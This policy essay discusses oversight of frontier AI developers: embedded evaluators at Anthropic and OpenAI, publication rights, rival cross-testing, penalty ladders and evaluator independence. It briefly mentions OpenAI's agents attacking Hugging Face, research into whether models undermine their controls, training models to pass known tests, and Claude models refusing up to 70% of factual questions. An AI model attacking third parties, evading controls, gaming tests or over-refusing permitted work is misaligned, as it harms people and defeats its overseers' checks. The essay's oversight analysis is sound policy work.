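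Anthropic's own reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted by the blogger Brittney Ball in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). He therefore wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

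The same day, Sam Altman called the commitment to give independent evaluators employee-level access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first partner, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, although no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluations, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

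The right to publish was harder to agree on. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both developers were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter calling for evaluators to have control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

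The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were more generous. It gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also describes two lower tiers for other evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. METR does not need approval, and its embedded team keeps its work secret even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

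A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with narrower tasks. Among them, METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Transluce would look for gaps in the safety tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire would study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

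The fourth, Apollo Research, would investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people for four months. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes the limits on their access.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
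| **Access** | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| **What the company can withhold** | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information that raises security, intellectual property or technical problems |
| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team like colleagues | OpenAI selects the employees, though Apollo can ask for others |
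| **Publication** | No company veto, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Apollo writes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact the evidence for them |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as support for the White House accord and did not mention the promise.

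Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, similarly complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR's report appears in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

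An evaluator that may investigate only agreed questions can test a company's claims, but it is unlikely to find a breach that nobody suspected. Apollo's work is therefore closer to an audit, while METR's work at Anthropic is closer to the bank supervision that Amodei had in mind. METR has some of the same freedom at OpenAI, where it can set its own priorities within the one training run it is examining.

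Even with its access to Anthropic, METR may have too few people to audit the company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His concern is reasonable, because the six must both read the company's records and run their own tests. They also only examine and report, so Anthropic still decides whether to delay a model.

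### What the Hugging Face investigators received

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The nonprofits had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report.

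The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually received. But they admitted that their drafting and redactions were influenced by a worry that a developer might not invite outsiders in after the next serious incident. An investigator with a legal right to the records would not need an invitation.

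### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining a law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, accept testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also regulate the pace of frontier development and limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in that research, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days.

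For an oversight body, the main advance is that evaluators would no longer need an invitation from the developer. In September Amodei asked governments to impose his first commitment on other companies, and in November he placed it within a wider set of legal duties. HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară* reports that government agencies or outside organisations could carry out the mandatory testing. However, the essay is an early outline, and Congress has passed no such law.

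### When rivals test each other

Rival developers have the skill to test a frontier model and little reason to overrate it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. They ran the tests through an API, and each relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could test the model itself. They published the results in August.

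Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models followed the order of priority among instructions well, but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often but gave more wrong answers.

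The exercise uncovered real differences, but it was a limited form of oversight. Neither company could inspect the other's training or unreleased models, so the tests could not have stopped a dangerous release. Each company also knew its own tests and models best, which made the scores hard to compare. The cooperation was voluntary, so either company could have ended it, and rivals that expect to test each other again have some reason to soften their criticism.

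A member-run body could reduce these problems by choosing the tests itself and assigning several members to run them on each model. Its own staff could then judge the results, so that no competitor decided whether a rival's model was safe.

### Judging a breach fairly

If a developer disputed a finding, Thomas would first offer it the chance to settle, aiming more to fix the problem than to punish. Formal hearings would be rare. After a hearing, the developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency, and finally to a federal court. Most disputes would probably be about technical facts, such as whether a test was valid, so settling them quickly makes sense.

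The judges should not be competitors. In Valencia's water court, the syndic from the canal in dispute steps aside, but in a market with five developers, the other four also have an interest in the result. A panel of independent governors would be fairer, with members' engineers available as witnesses.

A fair hearing also protects the body from lawsuits. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange because it had made its members cut off a Texas dealer's telephone connections without giving him reasons or a hearing. A group of AI companies that punished a rival in the same way could expect a similar lawsuit.

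### A ladder of penalties

A body could use seven kinds of penalty, arranged roughly from mild to severe. A voluntary body needs only its members' agreement to use some of them, but the strongest depend on the law.

| Penalty | Can a voluntary body impose it? | What the law could add |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Private warning** | Yes | Little |
| **2. Extra testing** | Yes, if members have agreed to give access | A right to test without the developer's consent |
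| **3. Published finding** | Yes, if the members' contract allows it | Protection from lawsuits over accurate reports |
| **4. Fine** | Only an amount that members accepted in advance | Larger fines that a company cannot avoid by resigning |
| **5. Suspension of a model** | Only by earlier agreement, and with some risk under competition law | An order that binds any developer at once |
| **6. Expulsion** | Yes | A ban on operating outside the body |
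| **7. Referral to government** | Yes, but the government can act only if the developer broke a law | A clear offence, and an agency with the power to stop it |

Thomas would have the self-regulatory body handle the lighter penalties, such as more tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. The agency would save its resources for large fines and for suspending models already in use. This division is practical if the two agree in advance who acts in an emergency.

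Fines are the hardest of the middle steps for a voluntary body, because American courts may refuse to enforce a contract penalty that is far larger than the likely loss. A member that objects could refuse to pay. Members could make collection easier by placing deposits with the body when they join.

### One breach, step by step

Suppose a voluntary body requires members to complete a biological-risk test before releasing a model. One member has three weeks of testing left when it hears that a competitor is about to launch, so it releases its model without finishing the test.

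This breach is easy to discover because the release is public and the body has no completed test on file. If the member had only started using the model internally, the body might have needed an embedded evaluator or a worried employee to find out.

By Tuesday the body knows that the member broke the rule, but not whether the model is dangerous. It should immediately ask the member to withdraw the model, or at least to block detailed answers about biology, while independent testers finish testing it. Unless the member agreed beforehand to suspend any untested model, the body cannot require it to do either.

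If the model passes, the body could publish its finding, require extra testing of the member's next two models, and impose a modest fine. A private warning would be too mild, since the breach was deliberate and the other members had obeyed the same rule though doing so was a burden. The good result was also partly luck, because the member released the model without knowing it would pass.

If the model fails, it should stay offline until better safeguards pass a repeat test. The fine should also exceed what the member gained. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $2.3 billion in three weeks. If the new model raised that revenue by 5%, the early release would have earned about $115 million. A fine of $1 million, the most Illinois can impose for a first violation of its law, would recover less than 1% of the gain.

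If the member refuses to withdraw a model that has failed, the body can only refer the case to a government or expel the member. It should refer the case first, while its contract still lets it inspect the company and collect evidence. The government might then find that the developer broke its own published safety framework, a violation that California can penalise. In November the state sued OpenAI over safety failures. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general cited 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. The court has not yet ruled, but the case shows that referral to a state is a realistic threat.

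None of these steps would help much if the member had published the model's weights on Monday. People would have copied them before the body met, so a rule for open-weight models has to prevent the release itself.

### Why expulsion may free the offender

An expelled developer keeps its models and customers, stops paying fees, and no longer has to delay releases for tests or let inspectors in. The body can no longer check on the company it was most worried about, and the remaining members have to compete with a company that isn't bound by their rules.

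The threat of expulsion deters a firm only if it would lose something it needs, such as a broker's right to trade or a nuclear plant's insurance. Membership of an AI body would have similar value if insurers, cloud providers or government departments refused to deal with non-members. Until they do, expulsion mainly lets the other members distance themselves from the offender.

A better penalty would remove the benefits of membership but keep the duties. The body could suspend the member's vote, its board seat and its right to display a certificate, while continuing to inspect it. Members could also agree when they join that inspections will continue for two years after they leave, and that they will forfeit their deposit if they block an inspection. A determined company could still break that agreement, but it would lose the deposit and have to explain the decision to its customers.

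### Checking the remedy

A fine is of little use if the developer doesn't fix the fault. Before the developer starts a repair, the body should write down what has to change, by when, and which test will show that the repair worked. Someone who did not design the repair should then run the test with new questions, because a developer could train a model to pass the old ones. A second test some months later would show whether the repair still works after updates to the model.

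Anthropic's delay of its next model shows why the terms need to come first. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed. The blog accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But investors learned only that there was a delay, not whether it achieved its purpose. If Anthropic had given METR the original schedule and a list of the improvements it wanted, METR could have checked whether the date moved and whether the improvements were made.

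Evaluators can also examine how a company responds to bad test results. According to Infobae, Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That may reveal more about the company's safety than another set of tests, because even a good test has no effect if managers ignore the results.

### Who checks the evaluators?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raised an old objection to Amodei's November proposals. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. His complaint applies equally to private overseers, who may have less experience and more commercial interests than officials.

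Evaluators need to be competent and independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a firm might help design a company's controls and then be hired to judge them. She wants assessors to disclose their business relationships, use defined criteria and have their work independently reviewed. Her own firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from such rules, but they are standard in financial auditing for good reason.

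The early evaluators show how hard independence is to achieve. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine. But Accenture, which Anthropic is paying, also earns money by helping businesses use AI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator hoping for such an offer would have a strong reason not to embarrass the potential buyer. A body could therefore require evaluators to disclose takeover talks and stop work while they last.

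Job moves create the same problem on a smaller scale. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief financial officer worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include cooling-off periods. Long bans would be harmful in a field with so few experts, because people might refuse to become evaluators at all. A body could pay departing staff while they wait out a ban of six months or a year, at a cost of about $1 million a year for a senior engineer.

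Another organisation, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could catch a lenient evaluator by repeating a sample of its tests. According to the column in Mint, the institute has more than 100 technical staff, no commercial conflicts and an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American equivalent. It cannot enforce anything, but a public disagreement with a private evaluator would at least prompt questions.

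### Who checks the board?

The board that judges developers should publish its decisions with reasons, so that readers can see whether it treated a large founding member more gently than a newcomer. Appeals protect developers from harsh decisions, but nobody in Thomas's procedure appeals against lenient ones. The body could let whistleblowers, or people harmed by a model, ask the supervising agency to review a case that the board closed without a penalty.

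Thomas would let the agency examine the body and punish it for failing to enforce its rules. The SEC did this in finance in 1996, when it censured FINRA's predecessor over the Nasdaq pricing scandal, and the association agreed to spend another $100 million over five years on enforcement. Congress's audit office also reviews the SEC's supervision of FINRA every three years. A voluntary body has no such oversight unless it invites outside reviewers and promises to publish what they find.

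Removing a bad board is more difficult. Members of a citizen association, such as Valencia's farmers, can vote out a lazy official, but developers could use the same power to remove a strict governor. Thomas would therefore let only the board remove its members, which would protect them from both companies and presidents. But if most governors had become too friendly with industry, they would be unlikely to remove one another.

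Securities law has a reasonable compromise. The SEC can remove a director of a self-regulatory body, after a hearing, for wilfully breaking the law or for failing to enforce the rules without a good excuse. An AI law could adopt the same grounds and let a court review each removal. A president could still press the agency to remove a director, but he would need evidence of misconduct, and a director who had enforced the rules strictly would have a good defence.

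### How much should the body publish?

Secrecy can encourage candour, as it may have done with the nuclear industry's confidential ratings, and developers will share more with a body that protects their trade secrets. Some findings are also dangerous to publish, such as a full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen, which would help people who want to make one.

But outsiders who can't see the results cannot tell a strict overseer of careful companies from a lenient overseer of careless ones. The public bears most of the risk from frontier models, so it has a stronger claim to see the results than it would in a dispute between irrigators. Publication also makes the milder penalties more effective, since a well-known company may fear a published finding more than a modest fine.

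The two aims conflict less if the body separates conclusions from technical details. It could publish the rule a developer broke, the penalty, the deadline for fixing the problem and the limits of the investigation, and keep the dangerous details private. METR's right to publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions helps, because readers learn that something important may be missing without learning what it is. In a member-run body, an independent reviewer with access to the full text should settle such disputes, since the developer has an interest in calling an embarrassing fact a trade secret.

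Delaying publication is another compromise. The American board that inspects accounting firms keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. This gives firms a reason to cooperate and to fix the problems. Twelve months is far too long for frontier AI, where a developer may release several models in that time, but 30 or 60 days could work for weaknesses that have caused no harm. If other people urgently need to protect themselves, for example because someone has stolen a model's weights, the body should tell them immediately.
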